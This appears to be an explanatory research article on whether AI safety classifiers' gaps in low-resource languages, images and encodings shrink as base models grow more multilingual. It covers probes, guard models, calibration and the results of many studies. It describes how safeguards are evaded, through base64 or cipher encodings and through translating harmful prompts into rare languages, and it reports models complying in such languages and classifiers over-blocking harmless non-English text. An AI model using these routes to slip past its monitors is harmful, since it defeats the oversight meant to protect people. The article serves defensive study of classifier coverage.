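# Will Safety Classifiers' Coverage Gaps Shrink as Base Models Become More Multilingual and Multimodal?

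## What is a safety classifier, and what is a coverage gap?

A safety classifier is a system that labels an AI model's input or output as harmful or harmless. Companies run classifiers alongside the model they offer to the public (the protected model) so that they can block a dangerous request, cut off an answer halfway or send a conversation to a human reviewer. Classifiers tend to work best on English text. They miss more harm, or block more harmless material, when the content is in a language with little text online, in an image or recording, or in an encoding. An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule. For example, base64 turns a sentence into a string of letters and digits, and some ciphers shift every letter along the alphabet. A coverage gap is the difference in a classifier's performance between English text and another language, modality (a kind of input, such as images or audio)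 or encoding.

Developers usually build a safety classifier by adapting a base model, a general-purpose model already trained on a very large body of text and often on images and sound. Base models have become more multilingual and multimodal over the years, which suggests that classifiers built on better base models will also cover more languages and media, and that the gaps will shrink. Whether that happens depends partly on how developers use the base model in the classifier, and partly on what counts as shrinking.

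### How a base model becomes a classifier

Anthropic describes the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. When they detect a request on certain topics, including cybersecurity, Anthropic's next most capable model answers instead. Approved users can get the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Because the classifier is a separate system with its own abilities, the model it protects may well understand a language or an image that the classifier does not.

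Developers can build a safety classifier from a base model by fine-tuning it, using a probe or prompting it. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples labelled by people or other models. The result is a guard model, a separate language model that only classifies. One example is the Qwen3Guard series, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes as a fine-tuned version of the general-purpose Qwen3 models.

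A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes for each word or piece of a word as it processes a text. The protected model has to compute them anyway, so a probe adds little computation. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built a probe of the same name for text, images and audio. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained another with about 350,000 adjustable parameters on the activations of Beam, a model with about 500 billion parameters. Running the probe on one additional graphics processor slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

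Prompting needs no safety training, because the developer just writes an instruction asking a general-purpose model whether a text is harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the protected model judges its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short request to assess the safety of the exchange. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

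*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds on a task related to harm detection, identifying conversations that could lead to serious real-world consequences. The probe, which read one layer of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, did about as well as fine-tuned or prompted models of intermediate size, with roughly a millionth of the computation. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) likewise found probes competitive with text-reading classifiers, with much less overhead. Developers also combine the kinds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a probe on the protected model scores each exchange to determine which ones go on to a separate classifier.

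How a classifier is built matters for the forecast because each kind gets its abilities from a different source. A guard model can be only as multilingual as its own base model, which is often far smaller than the model it protects. A probe uses the protected model's internal representations, so it should improve when that model does, provided the model represents new languages similarly enough to existing ones. A prompted model brings its full abilities to the task, and Zhang and colleagues expect this to help, reporting that self-assessment improves as models do.

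### How to measure a classifier

Take a test set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful and 900 harmless, and a classifier that flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful items that it catches, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Researchers often fold recall and precision into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

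F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / (0.80 + 0.64) ≈ 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Flagging all 1,000 messages would give perfect recall, but precision would drop to 10% and F1 to 0.18.

F1 depends on the share of harmful messages in the test set, so a classifier's F1 scores in two languages can differ merely because one test set has a larger share than the other. If one message in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in ten, the same classifier, with unchanged recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision below 2% and an F1 of about 0.03.

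Many classifiers output a score, and the system flags any item that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. With a threshold of 0.5, a message that scores 0.6 is flagged and one that scores 0.4 passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 flags both. A lower threshold can catch more harmful messages, but it can also flag more harmless ones. Calibration means setting the threshold to fit the data. Alfano and colleagues chose theirs to flag at most 5% of the harmless records in a validation set. At that setting, their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, and a prompted general-purpose model, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a much stricter setting, with a refusal rate of 0.1% on a collection of ordinary chats.

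Anthropic faced this trade-off with Fable 5. It launched the model with deliberately cautious settings and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a particular threshold. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A classifier can have a high AUROC but poor recall at the thresholds operators use. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but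 it caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best language model in the comparison caught 55%.

AUROC can also hide a coverage gap entirely. Suppose harmful English messages score around 0.9 and harmless ones around 0.3, while harmful Swahili messages score around 0.4 and harmless ones around 0.1. The ranking is perfect within each language, so AUROC is 1 in both. But with a single threshold of 0.5, recall is 100% in English and 0% in Swahili. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found a milder downward shift of this kind inside three models.

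A low-resource language, such as Swahili, has little text available for training. Researchers sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource tiers but define the tiers differently. Aziz and colleagues use a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource (such as German, Polish and Japanese), those between 0.1% and 1% are mid-resource (such as Arabic, Hindi and Thai), and those below 0.1% are low-resource (such as Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba). Joshi and colleagues instead use six classes, numbered 0 to 5. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) cautions that resource status has several dimensions, and criticises an earlier study for grouping Polish and Thai with Yoruba, which has far less language technology. A result for "low-resource languages" may rest on languages that another author would place a tier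 higher, so it is worth checking which languages a study included.

### Mismatched generalization

The usual explanation for coverage gaps goes back to a 2023 paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt. *Jailbroken* proposed mismatched generalization as one of two reasons that jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers pretrain a model on a large and varied body of data, then give it safety training on a smaller and less varied one, so the model has abilities that the safety training didn't cover. When a prompt relies on those abilities, the model can follow it competently, but its training to refuse does not carry over.

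In Wei and colleagues' clearest example, Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign when asked in plain English, but answered when the question was encoded in base64. They thought that large models probably learn base64 during pretraining and that safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. They listed Morse code, letter-shift ciphers, Pig Latin and translation into other languages as similar methods. Verma and colleagues extend the idea to images and audio.

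*Jailbroken* is about a model's own refusals, but its reasoning also applies to guard models, which are pretrained models with comparatively little safety training added. A guard model's base may understand Swahili while nearly every harmful example in its fine-tuning set is in English. Its ability to catch harmful Swahili prompts then depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves performance in another. Researchers call the transfer zero-shot when the target language had no safety training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard model, reports that in preliminary tests, training only on English left the miss rate for translated harmful prompts well above the English rate. The paper attributes this to the lack of training examples in other languages, not to an inability to reason across languages.

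An early version of their repair produced the opposite error because it added translations of only the harmful examples. The classifier came to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found both kinds of error in classifiers that screen AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When the researchers translated the user's request, open models of 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, and the classifiers that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. Neither problem shows up in an English-only test. A fall in missed harm is therefore weak evidence of a narrower gap unless the false-positive rate is also reported.

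On this account, a broader base model makes safety training in English more likely to carry over to Swahili, but it also adds to the languages and formats that training has to carry over to.

### What would count as shrinking

Suppose a developer rebuilds a guard model on a newer base model, and recall rises from 95% to 97% in English and from 70% to 85% in Swahili, with false positives unchanged.

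| | Old base | New base |
|---|---|---|
| English recall | 95% | 97% |
| Swahili recall | 70% | 85% |
| Gap in recall | 25 points | 12 points |
| English misses per 100 harmful messages | 5 | 3 |
| Swahili misses per 100 harmful messages | 30 | 15 |
| Swahili misses relative to English | 6 times | 5 times |

The gap in percentage points has halved, and so has the number of harmful Swahili messages that get through. But Swahili speakers are hardly better protected relative to English speakers, because English misses also fell, by two-fifths. The gap in points can even shrink while the ratio of miss rates grows. If English recall had risen to 98.5%, the gap would still have fallen, to 13.5 points, but the classifier would now miss ten times as large a share of harmful messages in Swahili as in English. The gap in points is useful for judging how much harm gets through, and the ratio is useful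 for judging whether speakers of different languages are treated equally.

The forecast could also refer to different gaps. One is the average gap across all the languages a classifier is meant to cover. This version is the easiest to satisfy, because steady progress in many well-supported languages can outweigh a lack of progress in a few. If 19 languages each trail English by 10 points and a twentieth trails by 40, the average gap is 11.5 points. If the gap then halves in the 19 languages and stays at 40 in the twentieth, the average falls to 6.75 points, even though speakers of the twentieth language see no improvement.

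Under a stricter reading, only the worst-performing language matters. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) shows how far that language can fall below the average, in a system that sorts news by topic rather than by harm. The system either labels an article itself or passes it to a person. A single threshold for 16 languages was supposed to keep the correct topic among the system's candidate labels 90% of the time, and it did so on average, but the figure for Somali was only 77.5%. Giving each language its own threshold fixed this without retraining, but the system then had to pass 43% of Somali articles to a person, up from under 10%.

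The third reading concerns a determined attacker, who can choose the channel. For most of the history of language technology, poor performance in a rare language hurt mainly the people who spoke it. According to *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), anyone can now translate a harmful request into such a language, which leaves security "only as strong as its weakest link". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that when Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages in 2023, the rate at which the prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

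An attacker can use any channel that the protected model understands and the classifier screens badly, including images, recordings and encodings as well as languages. The weakest channel may not be the classifier's worst language, because that language is useless to an attacker if the protected model cannot read it either. Even if a developer closed both the average gap and the worst one by bringing all 20 languages level with English, an attacker could still get through with questions in a letter-shift cipher, if the protected model answered them and the classifier scored them as harmless.

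## Why might a stronger base model close the gap without extra safety data?

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier on a newer base model with the same English safety examples as before. The classifier might get better at catching harmful Swahili messages even though nobody labelled any new ones, simply because the new base model knows more Swahili. Four things have to be true for this to work:

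1. The base model understands the language or modality. If it cannot tell what a Swahili message is asking for, a classifier built on it has almost nothing to go on.
2. The base model represents the same meaning in the same way, whatever form it arrives in. A model could understand both English and Swahili but use unrelated patterns of activations for them. A classifier trained on the English patterns would then fail to recognise the Swahili ones.
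3. Safety training attaches to that shared representation. It could attach instead to something only English has, such as words that often appear in harmful English requests.
4. The threshold carries over. One set on English lets harmful Swahili messages through if they score lower than English ones.

A better base model can understand inputs better and represent them in a way that is shared across more languages and modalities. It has less effect on the classifier's threshold, which the developer sets, and on which features the classifier learns to rely on during safety training, because those also depend on the training examples.

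### What base models understand

Anthropic tests its Claude models in English and 14 other languages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects. *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, reports each result as a percentage of the same model's English score. Its table compares a large and a small model from three generations, between late 2024 and late 2026.

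| | Spanish | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 96.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 (small) | 94.6% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.1% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 96.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 98.1% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The percentages overstate how well the oldest models did, because guessing among four options already earns 25%. In absolute terms, Anthropic reported that Haiku 3.5 answered 81.5% of the questions correctly in English and 37.6% in Yoruba, which is not far above guessing. The small model now does better in Yoruba than the large one did in Swahili two years earlier. The small models' results matter here because guard models are often built on small base models.

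Some of the latest jump may come from changes in the test. Anthropic tested the two older generations on professionally translated questions and the newest on a different set, Global-MMLU. The newest models also reasoned at maximum effort before answering, whereas the Claude 3.5 models answered without extended reasoning. A classifier that has to screen every message quickly may not be able to reason for that long.

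*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) covered more developers and much rarer languages. In it, 53 models translated English sentences into 29 languages and back, and three AI judges rated how much of the meaning survived. The scores run from 0 to 1. To check the judges, three professional linguists rated 300 of the translations, and the two panels' average ratings had a correlation of 0.78.

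The scores depended heavily on how much text a language has online. Across the 29 languages, the average score had a 0.86 correlation with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very few web pages. Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated documents and institutional investment can make up for a lack of web text, as with Maltese, an official EU language.

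Newer models improved mostly in low-resource languages. Between the earliest models (May 2024) and the latest (June 2026), the average score in ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. The average in high-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85.

Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect. On a scale that ends at 1, a score of 0.82 can rise by at most 0.18, while a score of 0.33 can rise by 0.67. High-resource languages achieved 17% of their possible gain (0.03 of 0.18), and low-resource languages achieved 27% (0.18 of 0.67). Low-resource languages improved more by this measure too, but by much less than the sixfold difference in raw points suggests. Models still lose over three times as much meaning in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

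The trend also comes from comparing different models rather than following the same ones over time. Burkert and colleagues had few models from before 2025, and the mix of developers changed from year to year. If the early models came from developers who paid little attention to rare languages, the average would rise once other developers joined the sample, even if no developer had improved. Anthropic's figures are closer to a longitudinal record because they follow successive models from one company, and they show the same trend.

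However, a newer base model is not always better in a particular language. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that other developers had fine-tuned to choose among fixed options, such as whether a request is harmful. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 were on average 15.4 points less accurate in Tamil than in English. The drop was 4.6 points for the two built on its predecessor, Qwen3.5, and 4.0 for those built on Google's Gemma 4. Qwen3.5 had the same weakness in Tamil before its developers fine-tuned it, so Qwen3.8 probably did not create the problem, but it did not fix it either. Across all 25 models and 13 languages, the language and the base model together explained 94% of the variation in how much accuracy a model lost.

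Exam and translation scores may also overstate how well a base model can recognise harm. In Du and colleagues' tests, models identified the topic of a text about as well in other languages as in English. When they had to judge whether a text was toxic, their accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. Similarly, Burkert and colleagues found that many models that translated well did little better than guessing on grammar questions that linguists had chosen to be hard. On average, models caught only 44% of the errors.

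The way researchers translate a test also affects the gap they measure. Du and colleagues gave the models the same questions in two versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine-translated version in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, switching to machine translation cut the gap with English from 15.3 points to 6.2. Many multilingual safety tests are translations of English ones, so they probably understate some of the gaps.

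### Finding a shared representation

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) reviews research reporting that multilingual models do much of their computation in middle layers that languages share, and keep some language-specific structure near the beginning and end. This makes sense if the early layers have to process input in a particular language and the last ones have to produce output in one.

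To build their probe, OmniGuard (Verma et al.), Verma and colleagues needed to know which layer of Llama 3.3 70B was the most widely shared. They took a set of English sentences and their translations, ran them all through the model and recorded the activations at every layer, averaged over the words of each sentence. They then compared sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For each layer, they calculated what they call the U-Score, or Universality Score:

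U-Score = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ cos(eᵢ, lⱼ)

Here N is the number of sentences, and eᵢ and lᵢ are the activations for the i-th English sentence and its translation. The first term is the average similarity between a sentence and its own translation, and the second is the average similarity between a sentence and the translations of all the other sentences.

The subtraction matters because some layers represent nearly all inputs similarly. If translations have an average similarity of 0.95 in one layer and unrelated sentences 0.93, the U-Score is only 0.02, because the layer hardly distinguishes one meaning from another. In a layer where translations average 0.70 and unrelated sentences 0.20, the U-Score is 0.50, even though the translations are less similar than in the first layer.

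The U-Score, averaged over the natural languages, peaked at layer 57 of 81. The score was much lower for encodings such as base64. Verma and colleagues used the same method to find layers in other models that are shared between text and images or audio.

Several studies suggest that such sharing grows with the amount of training text. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) followed the multilingual model EuroLLM through pretraining. It inserted one concept's activations, averaged over several languages, while the model was translating a different concept, to test whether the model's output would change to match. It found that shared concepts appear early in pretraining, and that how well a language aligns with them depends on its share of the training data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language. Even these models represented matching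 sentences in partly similar ways, and the similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

This suggests that safety classifiers may inherit broader coverage from newer base models, which tend to train on more text. But it also means that a language with a tiny share of the data may stay poorly connected to the other languages.

A better-shared representation across languages also doesn't guarantee that more learning carries over between them. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 small models from scratch on one or two languages each and varied only the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model reads it. Tokenizers often have few pieces for rarer languages, so they split words in those languages into many fragments. Giving each language a fairer share of the pieces made the models' representations of translations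 much more similar in the early and middle layers, but it made almost no difference to how much training on English helped a model predict text in another language. English helped with French, made little difference to German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the model had.

This result may not hold for classifiers, because the test measured whether learning two languages together makes a model better at predicting text, while a classifier must apply a distinction learned in one language to another. The models also had only a billion parameters, and none of the five languages was rare. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high U-Score as proof that safety training will transfer.

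### Training a classifier on shared meaning

After choosing layer 57, Verma and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from its activations whether a prompt was harmful. They started with 2,800 English examples, half of them harmful, and translated these into 52 other natural languages and 20 encodings, for a total of 73 "languages". They trained the network on about half of these (29 natural languages and 8 encodings) and left Llama unchanged.

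OmniGuard (Verma et al.) averaged 86.22% accuracy over the 53 natural languages. The choice of layer clearly affected results on four toxicity test sets, where the probe averaged 73.4% with layer 57 and between 59.1% and 68.3% with the three other layers tested.

The probe averaged 81.88% on languages missing from its training data. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged 75.13% after Verma and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same 37 languages and encodings as the probe. This comparison is closer to a test of whether a classifier inherits coverage from its base model, but 12 of the 36 unseen "languages" are encodings, so it is unclear how much of the probe's lead comes from natural languages. The probe also had the advantage of a base model ten times as large.

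A separate breakdown shows a smaller gap between high- and low-resource languages for the probe than for the original PolyGuard:

| | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard (Verma et al.) | 88.25% | 85.56% | 2.7 points |
| PolyGuard | 94.47% | 79.22% | 15.3 points |

The probe's gap is smaller partly because it did worse in high-resource languages. Several of the test sets, such as AdvBench, also contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them equals recall and doesn't drop when a classifier flags too much harmless text.

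The study's most direct evidence about inheritance comes from comparing the probe with its base model, Llama. Verma and colleagues asked Llama to say whether film reviews were positive or negative, in the same languages and encodings. The probe tended to be better at detecting harm where Llama was better at this task, as one would expect if a classifier inherits its base model's understanding.

However, the comparison is between languages within a single base model, so it doesn't test what happens when a developer replaces that model with a stronger one. Bad translations could also explain some of the correlation, since they would make both the reviews and the harmful prompts harder to read. In some languages, the probe detected harm fairly well even though Llama's judgement of the reviews was close to guessing. Perhaps a few recognisable words are enough to identify a harmful request. Verma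 and colleagues warn that the probe may fail if the base model does not understand the input.

OmniGuard (Verma et al.) still needed translated safety examples. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used only English examples to train three text-and-image models to refuse harmful requests. They first searched each model for neurons (individual units within its layers) that responded to harm in both text and images, and in both English and at least one other language. Disabling these neurons raised the success rate of harmful text requests from 20% to 51%, while disabling random neurons hardly changed it.

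They then retrained only the shared neurons, about 0.03% of the model's parameters. In Gemma 3 4B, the average attack success rate across six languages fell from 26.8% to 5.7% when the harm was mainly in the text, and from 29.8% to 6.1% when it was mainly in the image. For Chinese text, the rate fell from 36% to 6%, a larger drop than in English, where it fell from 30% to 12.5%.

This is good evidence that English safety training can affect a shared representation, at least when researchers target that representation. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target it, and *HaloGuard 1.0*'s early English-only training left much higher miss rates in other languages. Shi and colleagues also tested the models' own refusals rather than a separate classifier, and they didn't test any low-resource languages.

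*IndicGuard* (2026) tested how well a guard model for Indian languages worked in languages for which it had no training examples. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes) was about 4 to 8% lower in those languages than in the ones it had trained on. For user messages, the score ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. This was a favourable test because many of the region's languages are closely related, but detection of harms that depend on local culture and vocabulary still transferred less well.

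Safety training may have little to build on in languages that the base model has barely learned. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* found that Qwen2.5-14B's activations for harmful and harmless prompts form fairly distinct groups in English but overlap heavily in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. But researchers disagree about whether models fail to recognise harm in such languages or recognise it and fail to act on it.

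### Carrying the threshold over

A classifier can have all of this and still fail in Swahili because of its threshold. Du and colleagues measured how often this happens in 25 models, using the probability each model gave its chosen option as its confidence. They imagined an operator who accepts any answer above a certain confidence and sends the rest elsewhere, for example to a person. For each model, they set the threshold so that 95% of the accepted answers were correct in English.

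With the same threshold, only 90.6% of the accepted answers were correct in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so accepted answers were wrong twice as often in Tamil as in English. Outside English, the models' accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but their confidence fell by only 1.8. The mismatch was worse on safety questions, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. A model that wrongly labels a Swahili message harmless may therefore be confident enough that nobody checks the message.

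Setting a separate threshold for each language helps, but it requires labelled examples in that language. With 50 examples per language, Du and colleagues brought the accuracy of accepted answers back up to 93.7%, and with 500 they reached 94.9%. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough for their news and sentiment classifiers. That is far fewer than a training set contains, but for a safety classifier, someone still has to find or write harmful messages in each language and label them.

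A new threshold also cannot change how the answers rank by confidence. In Du and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil, so wrong answers outranked correct ones more often in Tamil. To restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the models answered only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English.

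Vangala and Navya report a more extreme case with Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages their sentiment classifier had not been trained on. The classifier used simple word and letter patterns instead of a pretrained base model. With a single threshold for all languages, it labelled 9% of Oromo tweets and 17% of Tigrinya tweets without human review, and got 34% and 38% of those right, about the same as guessing among three options. Separate thresholds prevented most of these guesses by sending at least 95% of the tweets in each language to a person, but the classifier still couldn't classify them reliably.

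## Do models recognise harm in rare languages, or does it only look that way?

Language models often answer harmful requests in Amharic or Yoruba that they refuse in English. The answers alone don't show whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but didn't act on it. In 2026, several research groups tried to tell the two apart by examining models' activations and reached conflicting conclusions.

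The answer matters for safety classifiers because a probe only requires the base model to recognise harm. If the model's activations separate harmful Amharic requests from harmless ones but the probe's scores are lower than in English, this is a calibration failure, which a developer can fix with a new threshold and a few labelled examples. If the activations barely separate the two, this is a representation failure. No threshold will fix it, and the developer needs a base model that understands Amharic better.

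Recognising harm and refusing a request can be separate, even in English. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, describe a user who asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which the model declined to write. A probe for harmful requests scored the message 0.998, while a probe for unsafe answers scored it 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the model's refusal was safe.

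### The harmfulness direction

To find out how a model represents harm, researchers often compare averages. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, record the activations at one layer at the end of each prompt, and average them within each set. If the averages are μ_H (harmful) and μ_N (harmless), the harmfulness direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

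The top line is the difference between the averages, and dividing by its length leaves only the direction. A new prompt x with activations h(x) then gets a harmfulness score by projection onto that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose a model had only two activations per prompt, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (3, 4) would score 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0, which is closer to the harmful average of 6.4 than to the harmless average of 1.4. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

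### Evidence that the signal survives

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it in 23 languages, using Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The models differed a lot. In Amharic, for example, Gemma refused 72.7% of harmful prompts and Qwen refused 4.4%.

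The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts when the models failed to refuse, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. When Aziz and colleagues removed the direction from the activations, the refusal rate for harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

But scores shifted downward in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range where the models usually refuse. Adding the direction to the activations restored many of the refusals, but it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages.

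Aziz and colleagues then used the scores as a classifier, with a separate threshold for each low-resource language. One or two labelled examples of each class were often enough to improve F1. Using 32 examples of each class, they built a system that adds the direction when the classifier flags a prompt and removes it otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

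A system that blocked every prompt the classifier flagged would have prevented some of the remaining failures. Using Qwen's activations, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but Qwen still answered most of the flagged prompts. In Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had labelled as harmless 94% of the harmful prompts that still got an answer.

A new threshold can repair a shift in scores but not a loss of separation, as an invented example shows. Suppose harmfulness scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer sets the threshold at 2, which works well in English. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the formula for AUROC in this situation:

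AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here d′ is the number of standard deviations between the two averages, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful score | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average harmless score | 0 | −2 | 0.8 |
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.556 |
| Recall at a threshold of 2 | 98% | 16% | 16% |
| False positives at a threshold of 2 | 2% | under 0.1% | 12% |
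| Recall at a threshold of −0.5 | | 93% | 93% |
| False positives at a threshold of −0.5 | | 7% | 90% |

With the English threshold, the classifier misses 84% of harmful prompts in both languages. A lower threshold catches nearly all of these in both, but in language B it also blocks nine out of ten harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that many low-resource languages are like language A.

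### Harder harmless prompts

Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as requests for health tips. A probe may tell these from requests for weapons or malware by topic alone, or by a few alarming words. A stricter test uses hard negatives, harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones.

The best-known collection is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, made by small edits to the safe ones, such as replacing the Python process with a person. The alarming word appears in both versions, so a model can't tell which is unsafe from that word alone.

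Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained one probe on AdvBench's harmful prompts and Alpaca's instructions, and another on XSTest. They trained both probes only on English, then used them to score translations into nine languages. Balani and Panda describe XSTest's 200 contrast prompts as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, but those prompts are harmful. If they had used them as safe examples, neither class would have contained anything harmful. The mistake is probably only in the description, because their class sizes of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts match XSTest's original labels.

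The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is a rough estimate based on the bell-curve formula. It gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the probe would wrongly flag if the developer set a separate threshold for each language to catch 90% of the unsafe ones.

| | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, hard negatives | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
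| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | under 1% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 11% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 21% |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 55% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 56% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 86% |

With ordinary harmless prompts, the probe seems to work in every language, much as it did in Aziz and colleagues' study. Hard negatives lowered AUROC by 0.003 in English and by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in mid-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource languages. The pattern was similar in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, where the AUROC for Amharic with hard negatives was 0.547. On this evidence, Amharic looks much more like language B.

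Bad translations could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and used chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared sequences of characters, to measure how closely they matched the originals. Amharic scored lowest, at 55.5. But Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Resource tier still predicted the drop after they controlled for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models.

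This control may miss the translation errors that matter most here. Many XSTest prompts depend on English idioms and double meanings, such as "killing time" or "a can of coke". A translator that translates "killing time" word for word could produce a strange or alarming sentence in Telugu, then translate it back into perfect English.

Balani and Panda also considered tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer uses per English word's worth of text. Qwen's tokenizer needed about 1.1 for Mandarin, 5.2 for Amharic and 8.2 for Telugu. When the tokenizer splits a word into many tokens, the model has to combine them before it can work out what the request means, which might weaken the signal at the end of the prompt.

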